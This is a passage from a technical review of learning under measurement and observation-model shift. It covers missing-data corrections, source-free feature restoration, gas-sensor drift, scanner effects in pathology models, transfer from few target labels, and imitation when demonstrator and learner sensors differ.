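The recorded data do not generally reveal how much is missing. A feature recorded for 25% of people could be present in 25% of them with nothing missing, or in 50% with half the entries missing. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless prove that the target predictor is identified. If m_p and m_q are the missingness rates of a feature in the source and target, its recorded rates reveal the ratio

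k = (1 − m_q)/(1 − m_p) = q(o ≠ 0)/p(o ≠ 0)

The true frequency of the feature cancels because it is the same in both domains.

In the vaccination example, k is 720/400 = 1.8. Entries go missing at random, so marked patients have a 2% risk under both forms, or about 14 admissions among the 720. Total admissions are still 36 per 1,000, which leaves about 22 among the 280 unmarked patients, or 7.7%. The calculation uses only the old labelled records and the new share of marked patients. It would give the same answer if 90% of adults were vaccinated and the unvaccinated had an 18% risk, figures that fit the old records equally well.

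If k is at most 1 for every feature, the learner can imitate the target by deleting each non-zero source entry with probability 1 − k. The altered source data have the same distribution as labelled target data, so the learner can train any type of model on them. This does not work when the target records more than the source, as with the new vaccination form, because the learner cannot restore individual missing entries.

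For a linear predictor, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that works in both directions:

β_q = E_q[oᵀo]⁻¹ (k ∘ E_p[oᵀa])

Here o is the row of recorded features, β_q is the list of target coefficients, and ∘ means element-by-element multiplication. When entries are missing at random, the average product of each feature and the label is multiplied by the share of entries that remain, so k converts the source average into the target one. Unlabelled target records supply E_q[oᵀo]. The correction for sensor noise has the same form, with k equal to 1.

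The formula in the paper's main text has 1 − k where the derivation in its appendix gives k. Without any shift, k is 1 and the formula should reduce to ordinary least squares, but the main-text version would set every coefficient to zero.

### Tests of the adjustments

Zhou and colleagues first tested two features that are copies of the same quantity. In the source, 90% of one copy's entries and 10% of the other's were missing, and in the target these rates were reversed. As a fraction of the label's variance, the unadjusted linear model's error was 1.26, worse than guessing the mean. The formula reduced it to 0.19, close to the 0.18 of a model trained on target labels. (The paper describes labels with a noise variance of 1, but errors this low are possible only with much less noise.)

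XGBoost, a decision-tree method, had an error of 0.17 on the same data without any adjustment. Trees can represent the rule that either copy is enough, and that rule holds no matter which copy is usually missing. In a second synthetic test, where the features were not interchangeable, unadjusted XGBoost had an error of 0.48, compared with 0.21 for the adjusted linear model.

The next tests used real features from three public datasets, artificial labels that were linear in the true features, and entries deleted at random. When the share of missing entries could rise or fall between domains, the formula again improved the linear models, but by less than before.

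| Dataset | No adjustment | Formula | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Bank | 0.480 | 0.442 | 0.433 |
| Thyroid | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.251 |

On real hospital data, both adjustments made predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues predicted deaths within 48 hours from the intensive-care records of two hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. The table shows how often a linear model ranked a patient who died above one who survived, where chance is 0.5.

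| Training and test hospital | No adjustment | Formula | Random deletion | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2, tested on 1 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Hospital 1, tested on 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The formula also roughly tripled the squared error in both directions. The hospitals probably had different kinds of patients, and their doctors may have chosen tests according to patients' conditions. Either would violate the method's assumptions. Rare features could add to the error. If a feature appears in 1% of 3,000 records at each hospital, k is estimated from about 30 patients at each and has a standard error of about 26%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the method when clerical practice changes suddenly at a single institution, where the patients are likely to be similar before and after.

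### Restoring a network's features

For images, there is rarely a formula for the sensor, and the new user may not have the source data because of privacy rules or its size. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) address this case in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They divide a trained network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which classifies the image from those numbers. If only the measuring system has changed, the extractor needs to produce the old features from the new images, and the final layer can stay the same.

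Before moving the network to the target domain, its developers store a histogram of each feature and class score over the source data, along with each one's smallest and largest values. The storage required depends on the number of features, scores and bins, but not on the number of images. The histograms are "soft", meaning that a value near the edge of a bin counts partly towards the neighbouring bin. Small changes to the network therefore change the histograms smoothly, which gradient-based training requires.

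The user then adapts the network to unlabelled target images:

1. Run a batch of target images through the network and compute the same histograms.
2. Measure the difference between each new histogram and the stored one with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and add up the differences.
3. Adjust the extractor to reduce the total, leaving the final layer fixed.
4. Repeat, at first changing only the earliest block of layers and then allowing later blocks to change one at a time.

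Image changes such as blur or altered brightness mainly affect the simple patterns that early layers detect. Adapting those layers first preserves more of what the later layers have learned.

Eastwood and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. The simpler one only updates the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. The other trains the network to make more confident predictions on target images. The table gives the best result from several versions of this second alternative. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

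| Target images | No adaptation | Rescaling only | Confidence training | Feature restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered handwritten characters | 29.5 | 46.2 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| Hardest alteration of the characters | 3.8 | 3.7 | 55.1 | 84.6 |
| Corrupted photographs | 57.8 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Tissue slides from four other hospitals | 55.8 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 89.7 |

Confidence training did slightly better on the tissue slides, where rescaling alone already gave mostly correct predictions and there were more than 15,000 target images per class. With only 50 images per class, feature restoration did better, at 87.0% against 83.7%. Its probabilities were also better calibrated. On the characters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for the most accurate confidence method. However, Eastwood and colleagues chose settings using labelled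 target images, which a user without target labels could not do.

Matching each feature's histogram separately does not guarantee that combinations of features match, and it can make predictions worse if class frequencies have changed. Suppose one feature is high for every patient with a lesion and low for everyone else, and 20% of source patients have lesions. At a hospital with the same scanner where half of the patients have lesions, the feature is correctly high for 50% of patients, and the unadapted network would classify everyone with a lesion correctly. Matching the stored histogram would force that 50% down to 20%, so at least three in five patients with lesions would get the feature value of a healthy patient.

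With a separate histogram for each class, a user who knows the new class frequencies could combine the histograms in the right proportions. But estimating those frequencies from the images normally requires a stable sensor, and here the sensor has changed.

### The information each remedy needs

| Available information | What it establishes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory calibration of both sensors | Each sensor's response to known states | The sensors behave differently in use |
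| Paired readings of the same states | How the new readings relate to the old ones | The two sensors share errors, or the old one has drifted |
| Unlabelled target readings alone | How often each reading occurs | A change in the states looks like a change in the sensor |

In the linear example, the best slope is 0.5 if the new sensor's noise variance is 1 and 0.875 if it is 0.25, so a laboratory measurement of that variance would show which slope to use. The laboratory also has to measure the old sensor's noise, because the learner needs it to recover the true slope from the attenuated one.

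Many calibration studies instead estimate the average true value for each reading. This relation usually changes with the spread of the true values, as the earlier example from Li and colleagues showed. They identify *Berkson-like* error as an exception. With this error, the true values scatter around the reading, rather than the readings around the true value, as when researchers assign every resident the average pollution level of their district. A calibration from one study then also holds in another.

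Paired readings from two sensors can replace laboratory measurements of sensor noise if the sensors' errors are independent. The covariance between the readings then equals the variance of the states, and subtracting it from the variance of each sensor's readings gives that sensor's noise variance. If fog makes both sensors read high, the covariance includes the shared error and is larger than the variance of the states.

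A simpler use of paired readings is to predict the old sensor's reading from the new one and feed the prediction to the old model. In the example, the predicted old reading is half of the new one, and multiplying by the old slope of 0.8 gives a total slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The error is 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.50. The total slope is too low because the prediction already corrects for the new sensor's noise, and the old slope adds a correction for the old sensor's noise that is no longer necessary.

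### Gas sensors that age

Metal-oxide gas sensors measure how a gas changes the electrical resistance of a material, and the response drifts as the material ages. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, followed a commercial device with 62 sensors for 12 months, making 700 recordings of three substances under controlled conditions. Before each exposure, they measured the sensors' baseline resistance in clean air. Over the year, the standard deviation of each sensor's baseline resistance was 26% to 41% of its average, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% within a day. A sensor's stability within a day was almost uncorrelated with its stability over the year (−0.08).

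Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning*, measured how sensor ageing affects predictions. Their chip has four sensing units at different temperatures and detects gases that overheating batteries release. They trained a network on data from the fresh chip, then tested the network after the chip had run continuously for 30 and 60 days. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

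| Task | Fresh chip | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days, 100 labelled samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a target gas present? | 99.5 | 97.6 | 94.8 | – |
| Which gas? | 99.9 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 83.5 |
| What concentration? | 98.1 | 57.7 | 30.7 | 72.9 |

Changes in gas frequencies cannot explain the losses at 30 days. The fresh and 30-day datasets had almost the same composition, about 76% air and 6% of each gas, and the same range of concentrations. The same gas at the same concentration gave different readings after 30 days, so the change is better described as an observation-model shift than as covariate shift, the term Luo and colleagues use.

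The network partly compensates for drift by using the relative pattern across the four units as well as the strength of the response. At 30 days, four standard models scored only 19% to 36% on identifying the gas. The large sample sizes overstate the evidence because the chip recorded 20 samples per second, so the 102,178 samples in the 30-day test amount to about 85 minutes of data.

Humidity can also change the readings without any ageing. When Luo and colleagues raised the relative humidity from 20% to 80%, the baseline resistance of the four units fell by 49% to 68%. A correction based only on unlabelled readings could therefore adjust for ageing when only the humidity has changed.

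Some methods attempt the correction from unlabelled readings anyway. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) starts with labelled readings from an early period, then adapts continuously as unlabelled readings arrive. The design of the test data matters for such methods. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes an analysis by Dennler and colleagues of a widely used 16-month dataset, whose creators presented the gases in batches. The baseline jumped between recording sessions, often when the gas changed, so a classifier could score well by recognising the session instead of the gas. Wörner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring all their substances each day, although always in the same order.

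### Tissue slides on several scanners

Pathologists increasingly use *foundation models*, large networks trained on many tissue images, to turn a slide into features for other programs. These models are newer and much larger than the networks in the feature-restoration tests but are still sensitive to the scanner. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five devices.

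Comparisons between hospitals usually mix differences in scanners with differences in patients and tissue. Scanning the same tissue on several scanners isolates the scanner differences. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, for a total of 2,400 aligned images. It also introduces a training method that penalises a model for responding differently to altered versions of an image. The method made predictions more consistent between scanners without reducing task performance.

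*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used a similar dataset, in which seven scanners and 13 staining conditions give 91 versions of the same material from 46 organs. In plots of the features, changing the scanner seemed mostly to move the whole cloud of points without altering its shape, which suggests that subtracting an offset might be enough to correct for the scanner. The study instead retrained the models and tested whether they could match an image to the same piece of tissue on another scanner. This is difficult because neighbouring pieces look almost identical, so a scanner-sensitive model tends to choose a neighbour or an image from the same scanner. Retraining made the features less sensitive to the scanner, and this insensitivity appeared at an earlier layer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream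 performance* (2026) likewise recommends using matched scans to improve models after their initial training.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, leave the foundation model unchanged and correct its features. They use paired scans to learn how features differ between scanners. For a new slide, they use other regions of the same slide to help predict the scanner's effect on the region of interest, so the user needs only one scan. Across two models and the five SCORPION scanners, the correction reduced the average distance between features of the same tissue on different scanners by 16% to 39%. The correction was less effective when the other regions came from unrelated slides scanned on the same scanner, so the slide itself provides useful information.

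A smaller distance does not by itself make diagnoses more accurate. In the linear example, halving the noisy sensor's readings reduces their mean squared distance from the old sensor's readings from 1.25 to 0.75, but adds no information about the state. Scanning slides with known diagnoses on both devices would show whether the correction also reduces diagnostic errors.

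## Learning a changed rule from few target labels

If the rule can change in any way, the learner can't infer the new rule from unlabelled target readings, however many there are, so it needs some labels from the target domain. A few dozen labels are rarely enough to train a new predictor, but they can be enough to correct an old one if the old and new rules resemble each other in a known way.

### Why unlabelled readings are not enough

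In the icy-road example, suppose two possible targets both have "ice" readings 26% of the time. In the first, the driver behaves as in the source and brakes after 65% of "ice" readings and 12% of "dry" ones. In the second, the probabilities of braking and not braking are swapped, so the driver brakes after 35% of "ice" readings and 88% of "dry" ones.

The source data and the unlabelled target readings have the same distribution for both targets, so any algorithm that uses only these data will produce the same predictor for both. At each reading, the predictor's error probabilities in the two targets add up to one. Its overall error rates do too, so it is wrong at least half of the time in at least one target. For example, the copy of the driver that brakes on "ice" and not on "dry" has an error rate of 18% in the first target and 82% in the second. The same construction works for any pair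 of opposite rules with two actions.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe a version of this problem in training data with wrong labels. The process that corrupts the labels cannot be identified without correctly labelled examples, so researchers usually assume that it depends only on the true label, not on the input.

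A handful of labels would distinguish the two drivers. But if every rule is possible, a label at one reading carries no information about the rule at any other. That is manageable with two readings and hopeless with images, which almost never repeat exactly. A small set of labels is useful only with an assumption that links the readings to one another or the new rule to the old one. (A learner that can ask an expert for labels during a task can at least choose where to get them.)

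### Combining source and target estimates

The simplest assumption is that the old rule is nearly right. Suppose the learner wants the probability of braking after one particular reading, has 50 target labels for it, and the true probability is 0.5. The share of braking among those labels has variance v = 0.5 × 0.5/50 = 0.005. The source is so large that its estimate has no sampling error, but it is off by b because the rule has changed. If the learner puts weight λ on the source estimate and 1 − λ on the target estimate, the mean squared error is

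λ²b² + (1 − λ)²v

The best weight on the source estimate is v/(v + b²), where v is the variance of the target estimate and b is the source estimate's error. When v is 0.005, the weight is 0.03 if the source is off by 0.4 and 0.67 if it is off by 0.05. The source estimate adds as much precision as 0.25/b² extra target labels, which is about 1.6 labels in the first case and 100 in the second, even if the source contains millions of examples.

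The learner doesn't know b. The squared difference between the two estimates averages b² + v, so the learner can estimate the weight as v divided by that squared difference, with a maximum of 1. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points, using a normal approximation. With target labels alone, that error is always 7.1.

| Source off by | Best weight | Error with best weight | Error with estimated weight |
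|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.17 | 0.15 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.03 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Estimating the weight loses much of the benefit when the source is good, and does worse than ignoring the source when the source is moderately wrong. The 50 labels are too noisy to show reliably whether the source is off by 0.05 or 0.17. Fixing the weight at 0.67 is even riskier, because the typical error rises to 27 points if the source is off by 0.4.

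A reliable upper limit on b avoids this problem. If the source is known to be off by at most 0.1, giving it a weight of one third keeps the typical error to at most 5.8 points, which is lower than the error from the target labels alone. But the limit has to come from outside knowledge or from many more labels.

### Small and sparse differences

The same idea extends to a whole predictor. The learner fits the target labels with a penalty for moving its coefficients away from their source values. In the one-number example, a squared penalty has exactly the same effect as adding imaginary target labels that agree with the source. If b is 0.05, the best penalty corresponds to 100 such labels.

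If only a few parts of the rule have changed, but by a lot, a different penalty works better. Suppose five of a linear predictor's 1,000 coefficients have changed. The learner can subtract the source predictions from the target labels and fit the difference with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. When the inputs aren't too strongly correlated, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 5 × log(1,000), or about 35, rather than to 1,000.

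Whether a change is sparse depends on how the learner describes the rule. When the driver starts to brake on only half of icy occasions, one number changes, the probability of braking on ice. If the rule is described in terms of sensor readings, two numbers change. The probability of braking falls from 0.65 to 0.38 after an "ice" reading and from 0.12 to 0.11 after a "dry" reading. If the learner knows the sensor's error rates and the frequency of ice, and knows that behaviour on dry roads hasn't changed, labels after "ice" readings are enough to estimate both. Fifty such labels give the new probability after "dry" with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points from fifty labelled "dry" readings alone.

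### Posterior drift

Another assumption is that the two rules agree on which action is more likely, though they may disagree on how likely it is. Cai and Wei (2019) study this case, which they call *posterior drift*, in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*. In the simple version of their model, the source probability is an increasing function of the target probability that maps one half to one half. Readings have almost the same distribution in both domains.

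In crowdsourced labeling, for example, volunteers make more mistakes than experts, but if they are right more than half of the time on every image, the majority answer is the same for both groups. The assumption fails if volunteers consistently mistake one kind of image for another. It also fails for the driver who brakes only half the time when the road is icy, because the probability of braking after an "ice" reading falls from above one half to below it.

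Cai and Wei measure the usefulness of the source with an exponent γ. If the target probability at a reading differs from one half by t, the source probability must differ from one half by at least a constant times t^γ. With a constant of 1 and a target probability of 0.6, the source probability is at least 0.6 if γ = 1 but could be as low as 0.51 if γ = 2. Cai and Wei prove that n source labels are worth about

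n^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d))

target labels, where d is the number of features and β, at most 1, measures how smoothly the target probability varies. With two features and β = 1, and ignoring constants, 10,000 source labels are worth 10,000 target labels if γ = 1, about 460 if γ = 2 and 100 if γ = 3. If γ is below 1, as when experts label the source and volunteers the target, a source label is worth more than a target label.

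The result also holds with no target labels. The assumption rules out the opposite driver, and the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. Target labels then only speed up learning, although the learner would still need them to estimate the probabilities themselves.

The method behind the theorem is a weighted nearest-neighbour vote. It classifies a new input by averaging the labels of the nearest source examples and the nearest target examples, with a different weight for each domain. The best weights depend on γ and β, which are normally unknown, so Cai and Wei also give an adaptive version that adds neighbours one at a time and stops when the vote is far enough from a tie, given the number of neighbours. Adapting this way adds only a logarithmic factor to the error bound. In *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, Liu, Li and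 Shang (2020) assume that the source distribution is smooth too, and find that the best possible rate then depends on the relative smoothness of the two domains.

Cai and Wei tested the adaptive method on satellite data, using 50 expert labels and 25 to 800 crowdsourced ones to tell farmland from forest. On 166 other expert labels, it was more accurate than a method that pooled all the labels as if they were equally reliable, especially with 100 to 400 crowdsourced labels. They didn't compare the adaptive method with a classifier trained on the 50 expert labels alone, so the results don't show how much the crowdsourced labels added.

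If the source and target rules rank readings in the same order, but the function from source to target probabilities doesn't map one half to one half, the learner needs target labels to find the source score at which the target probability crosses one half. The learner searches along a single dimension, however many features the input has, so a modest number of labels can be enough.

### A missing variable

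A rule can also appear to change because the learner lacks a variable that matters. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. Trained in West Virginia without information on education, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same input data had different chances of having a job in the two states. After the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

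If the rule is stable given some set of variables, an analyst needs target labels only to find that set, but even this takes more than a few. With 50 labels, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is about 7 points, so a nine-point improvement like the one in Maryland would be hard to confirm. Cai and colleagues knew that education was the missing variable because they had removed it themselves, but another analyst would have to propose it from knowledge of the subject.

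### Weighting readings and labels together

With a small labelled sample from the target, a learner can also extend importance weighting to a changed rule. The *joint* weight is w(o, a) = q(o, a)/p(o, a), which is the ordinary weight for the reading multiplied by q(a|o)/p(a|o). For the driver who brakes on half of icy occasions, the weight after an "ice" reading is 0.58 for braking moments and 1.80 for non-braking ones. Applying these weights turns the source's 170 braking and 90 non-braking moments into 98 and 162, which gives the correct probability of braking, 0.38.

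For images, the learner can estimate joint weights with dynamic importance weighting, the method mentioned earlier that alternates between estimating weights and training the network. The version that Fang and colleagues recommend in their 2020 paper works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on the source data without weights.
2. Take a small batch of source examples and a small batch of labelled target examples, and compute the network's loss on each example.
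3. Use kernel mean matching to choose source weights that make the weighted distribution of source losses resemble the distribution of target losses.
4. Update the network on the weighted source batch, holding the weights fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches.

Reducing each example to its loss makes matching one-dimensional. If some source labels are wrong, a partly trained network tends to have high losses on them, while its losses on correctly labelled target examples are mostly low. Matching the source and target loss distributions therefore gives little weight to the wrongly labelled examples. The weights only have to make the average weighted source loss close to the average target loss for the current network, so they don't have to equal the true ratio.

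Fang and colleagues tested this by corrupting the labels of standard image datasets and providing 1,000 correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced 40% of the labels at random. Dynamic weighting reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for weights from a network trained beforehand and then frozen, and 44.3% for weights from the raw images.

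### When the source lacks some target cases

Joint weights require the source to contain every pair of reading and label that occurs in the target, not just every reading. If the source driver always brakes after an "ice" reading, there is no example of not braking after that reading to give more weight to. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the target contains pairs that never occur in the source, the weighted source loss is lower than the true target loss for every predictor, because the weighted average leaves out the missing pairs.

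Their remedy uses an outlier detection method to divide the labelled target examples into those that resemble the source data and those that don't. It uses the first group to compute the importance weights and adds the second directly to the training data. In a toy example, the source covers two squares of a two-by-two grid, and the target covers all four, with one labelled target example in each. Ordinary joint weighting failed completely for one arrangement of the classes, while the new method still separated them well. But in the parts that the source doesn't cover, the learner has only the few target labels to learn from.

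### The accelerated version

Dynamic weighting is slow because it solves a full optimisation problem for every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a single small gradient step that starts from the examples' previous weights. An exact solution would soon be out of date because the network changes after every batch. The method can also match the losses using other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in KLIEP.

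On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, the new method cut the time for one pass through the data from 5.7 hours to 16 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for training without weights. At these speeds, 300 passes would take 71 days with the old method and about three and a half days with the new one. The table gives accuracies in per cent with 40% of source labels replaced at random. The experiments used 20,000 correctly labelled images for ImageNet and 1,000 for each of the other datasets.

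| Dataset | Correct labels only | No weights | Random weights | Dynamic | Accelerated (Kullback–Leibler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.3 | 62.9 | 73.5 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.1 | 62.9 | 82.7 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.2 | 38.7 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.6 | 57.7 | – | – | 65.9 |

Random weights, which use no target labels, account for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, probably because they make wrong labels harder to memorise. The number of correct labels also makes surprisingly little difference to the accelerated method. Cutting the number from 1,000 to ten lowered its accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.1%, although the original method's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 61.0%. Ten images are unlikely to include all ten classes, so they can't contain much information about the correct rule.

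So few labels can be enough in these tests because, even when 40% of labels are replaced at random, the correct label is still the most common one for any kind of image. The source and target rules therefore give the same best answer, as in posterior drift, and a learner could in principle find it without any target labels. The 2026 experiments cover this kind of label noise and changes in class frequencies. They don't show how well ten or 1,000 labels would correct for a change in the most likely answer, as when doctors redefine a diagnosis.

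### Summary statistics instead of labels

Hospitals often can't share patient records but do publish averages. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, use such averages to adjust models that predict recurrence after surgery for colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver. Their data come from six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. Among patients treated with surgery alone, the share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62%. For a model trained at Johns Hopkins, where recurrence was common, predicted and observed risk differed on average by less than 0.10 at two other high-risk centres but by nearly 0.35 at Graz, where recurrence was much rarer.

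Their first method adjusts a model towards a broad population rather than a particular hospital. It sorts the training patients into eight groups by predicted risk, then weights the groups to match a risk distribution simulated from the mean and standard deviation in a published meta-analysis. These weights improved average calibration at other centres for three of five training cohorts with surgery alone and four of five with added chemotherapy. The models' ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed.

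Bertsimas and colleagues call these "concept weights" and attribute the improvement mainly to correcting concept shift. However, each weight depends only on a patient's predicted risk, and so only on the patient's covariates. Such weights change the mix of patients but not how often the cancer returns among patients with the same covariates. A more likely explanation for the improvement is that the model is too simple or too heavily smoothed to fit every group, so changing the mix changes its predictions.

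The second method does use a statistic from the target hospital, the average five-year outcome. It chooses the published model whose training cohort had the most similar average. The difference in averages was strongly correlated with poor calibration, at 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 with chemotherapy. But a well-calibrated model could still be of little help in choosing treatments. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between about 0.2 and 0.45.

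A single average can't show where a rule has changed. Suppose the driver starts braking on only half of icy occasions, and the overall share of moments when the driver brakes falls from 26% to 18%. A learner that knows only this figure could lower the log-odds of braking by the same amount after every reading until the average matches. This would give braking probabilities of 0.50 after "ice" and 0.07 after "dry", while the true ones are 0.38 and 0.11.

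### Dividing a loss of accuracy

Before choosing a correction, an analyst may want to know how much of a drop in accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed rule. Cai and colleagues propose a way to separate the two effects that requires enough target labels to evaluate a model, but fewer than training one would require.

Let R_p(o) be the model's average loss at reading o under the source rule and R_q(o) its average loss there under the target rule. The two are comparable only at readings that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution s(o), proportional to p(o)q(o)/(p(o) + q(o)), which is large where both domains have many examples. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

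- E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p], for moving from source inputs to shared inputs under the old rule
- E_s[R_q − R_p], for changing the rule at the shared inputs
- E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q], for moving from shared inputs to target inputs under the new rule

The weights for the averages over s come from a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. When the two samples are of similar size, these weights can't become extremely large, as ordinary importance weights can, because they are proportional to the classifier's probabilities rather than its odds.

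Suppose ice becomes more frequent, covering the road half of the time, and the driver now brakes on only half of those occasions. The error rate of the copy that brakes on "ice" and not on "dry" rises from 18% to 34%. The table shows two ways to divide this 16-point increase, depending on whether the analyst has recorded only the sensor readings or also the true condition of the road.

| Term | By sensor reading | By road condition |
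|---|---|---|
| Source to shared inputs | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Changed rule | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Shared to target inputs | 5.4 | 5.9 |

How much of a shift counts as a changed rule depends on which variables are recorded. More frequent ice changes the probability of braking given a reading, but not the probability of braking given the road's condition. If only the readings are recorded, part of the weather's effect therefore counts as a changed rule. Similarly, leaving out education in the West Virginia example made a difference in populations look like a changed rule.

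The terms also don't show what would happen if only the inputs or only the rule changed. More frequent ice alone would leave the copy's error rate at 18%, yet the right-hand column attributes 5.9 points to the inputs. The last term uses the new rule, under which the copy makes more errors on ice, so it includes the combined effect of both changes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

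Overlap matters because the method can't compare rules at inputs that only one domain contains. In another employment test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to the last term, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. But if the rule for older people had differed between the domains, that difference would have appeared in the same term. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

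Reducing one term can increase another. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network on satellite images to produce features with similar distributions in both domains. The method reduced the loss from changed features, as intended, but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels, and the network was no more accurate in the target domain than one trained normally. Jin and colleagues found in the repeated social-science experiments that recording more variables doesn't always make the rule stable.

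## Imitation when demonstrator, observer and learner have different sensors

If demonstrators behave as before and only the sensors change, a learner may not need any labels from the target domain. Given how each sensor responds to each state, the learner can infer the demonstrators' rule for choosing actions from a recording, then use that rule to find the right action for its own readings. How well this works depends on how much information the recording has lost.

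### Three readings of one state

Etesami and Geiger distinguish three observations of the same state x. The demonstrator acts on o_D, such as a driver's view through the windscreen. An observer, such as a drone above the road, records o_S (the S stands for "spectator"). The learner will receive o_T from its own sensors. The log contains o_S and the action a, but neither x nor o_D. It can also contain an outcome z, such as what the other cars did next.

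As before, the sensors err independently given the state. The same action in the same state has the same effects in both domains. The aim is a policy whose actions and outcomes in each state are as close as possible to the demonstrator's. If the new agent has the same kind of sensor as the demonstrator, the best policy is the demonstrator's own, but the learner must still infer it from a log that doesn't contain o_D.

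### The missing indicator light

Drone recordings show where cars are and how fast they move, but not their indicator lights. Suppose a driver is about to overtake a slower car in the next lane. If the slower car signals, the driver slows down and lets it pull out. Otherwise the driver keeps going and the slower car stays in its lane. In this invented example, the slower car signals in 20% of otherwise identical encounters.

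The recording gives a 20% probability of slowing down in every such encounter, so a new car that copies p(a|o_S) slows down at random in 20% of them. The slower car still pulls out in 20% of encounters, and in 80% of those the new car hasn't slowed down. So 16% of encounters could end in a crash, compared with none in the recording. The new car slows down as often as the human drivers did, so comparing how often each action occurs would not reveal the problem.

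The recording is also misleading about the effects of actions. No car in it ever pulls out in front of a driver who keeps going, so keeping going appears to stop other cars from changing lanes. But if the new car keeps going regardless of the light, a car will pull out in front of it 20% of the time. The light is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and recording more traffic without recording the light doesn't help.

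### Inverting the sensor

When the recording is noisy but still contains some trace of the state, the learner can often undo the noise. The joint distribution of recorded readings and actions is

p(o_S, a) = Σₓ p(o_S, a, x) = Σₓ p(o_S|x) p(x, a)

Because o_S and a are independent given the state, the second step gives one linear equation per possible reading for each action. The unknowns are the values of p(x, a), and the coefficients come from the sensor model, which the learner knows. If the log includes outcomes, the same equations hold for each combination of action and outcome.

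In the icy-road example, the driver sees the road itself, so o_D is the state. The 90% accurate sensor records braking together with an "ice" reading in 17% of moments, and braking together with a "dry" reading in 9%. If u is the probability of ice and braking together, and v is the probability of a dry road and braking together, then

0.9u + 0.1v = 0.17
0.1u + 0.9v = 0.09

Adding the equations gives u + v = 0.26, and subtracting them gives u − v = 0.10, so u is 0.18 and v is 0.08. In the same way, the 26% share of "ice" readings implies that the road is icy 20% of the time. Dividing 0.18 by 0.2 and 0.08 by 0.8 recovers the driver's rule of braking with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.1 otherwise.

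The learner can now use this rule with any sensor with known error rates. For a new car with the 70% accurate sensor, averaging the rule over the states possible after each reading gives the correct values from the earlier table, 0.39 after "ice" and 0.18 after "dry", without any labeled data from that car.

The solution divides by 2r − 1, where r is the sensor's accuracy, so errors grow as r approaches 50%, as with the poor hospital scanner. The table shows the approximate standard error of the estimated probability of braking on ice, after 10,000 recorded moments with a known sensor model.

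| Sensor accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 1.6 points |
| 70% | 4.5 points |
| 60% | 9.5 points |
| 55% | 19 points |

A 55% accurate sensor would need about 830 times as many recorded moments as a perfect one for the same precision.

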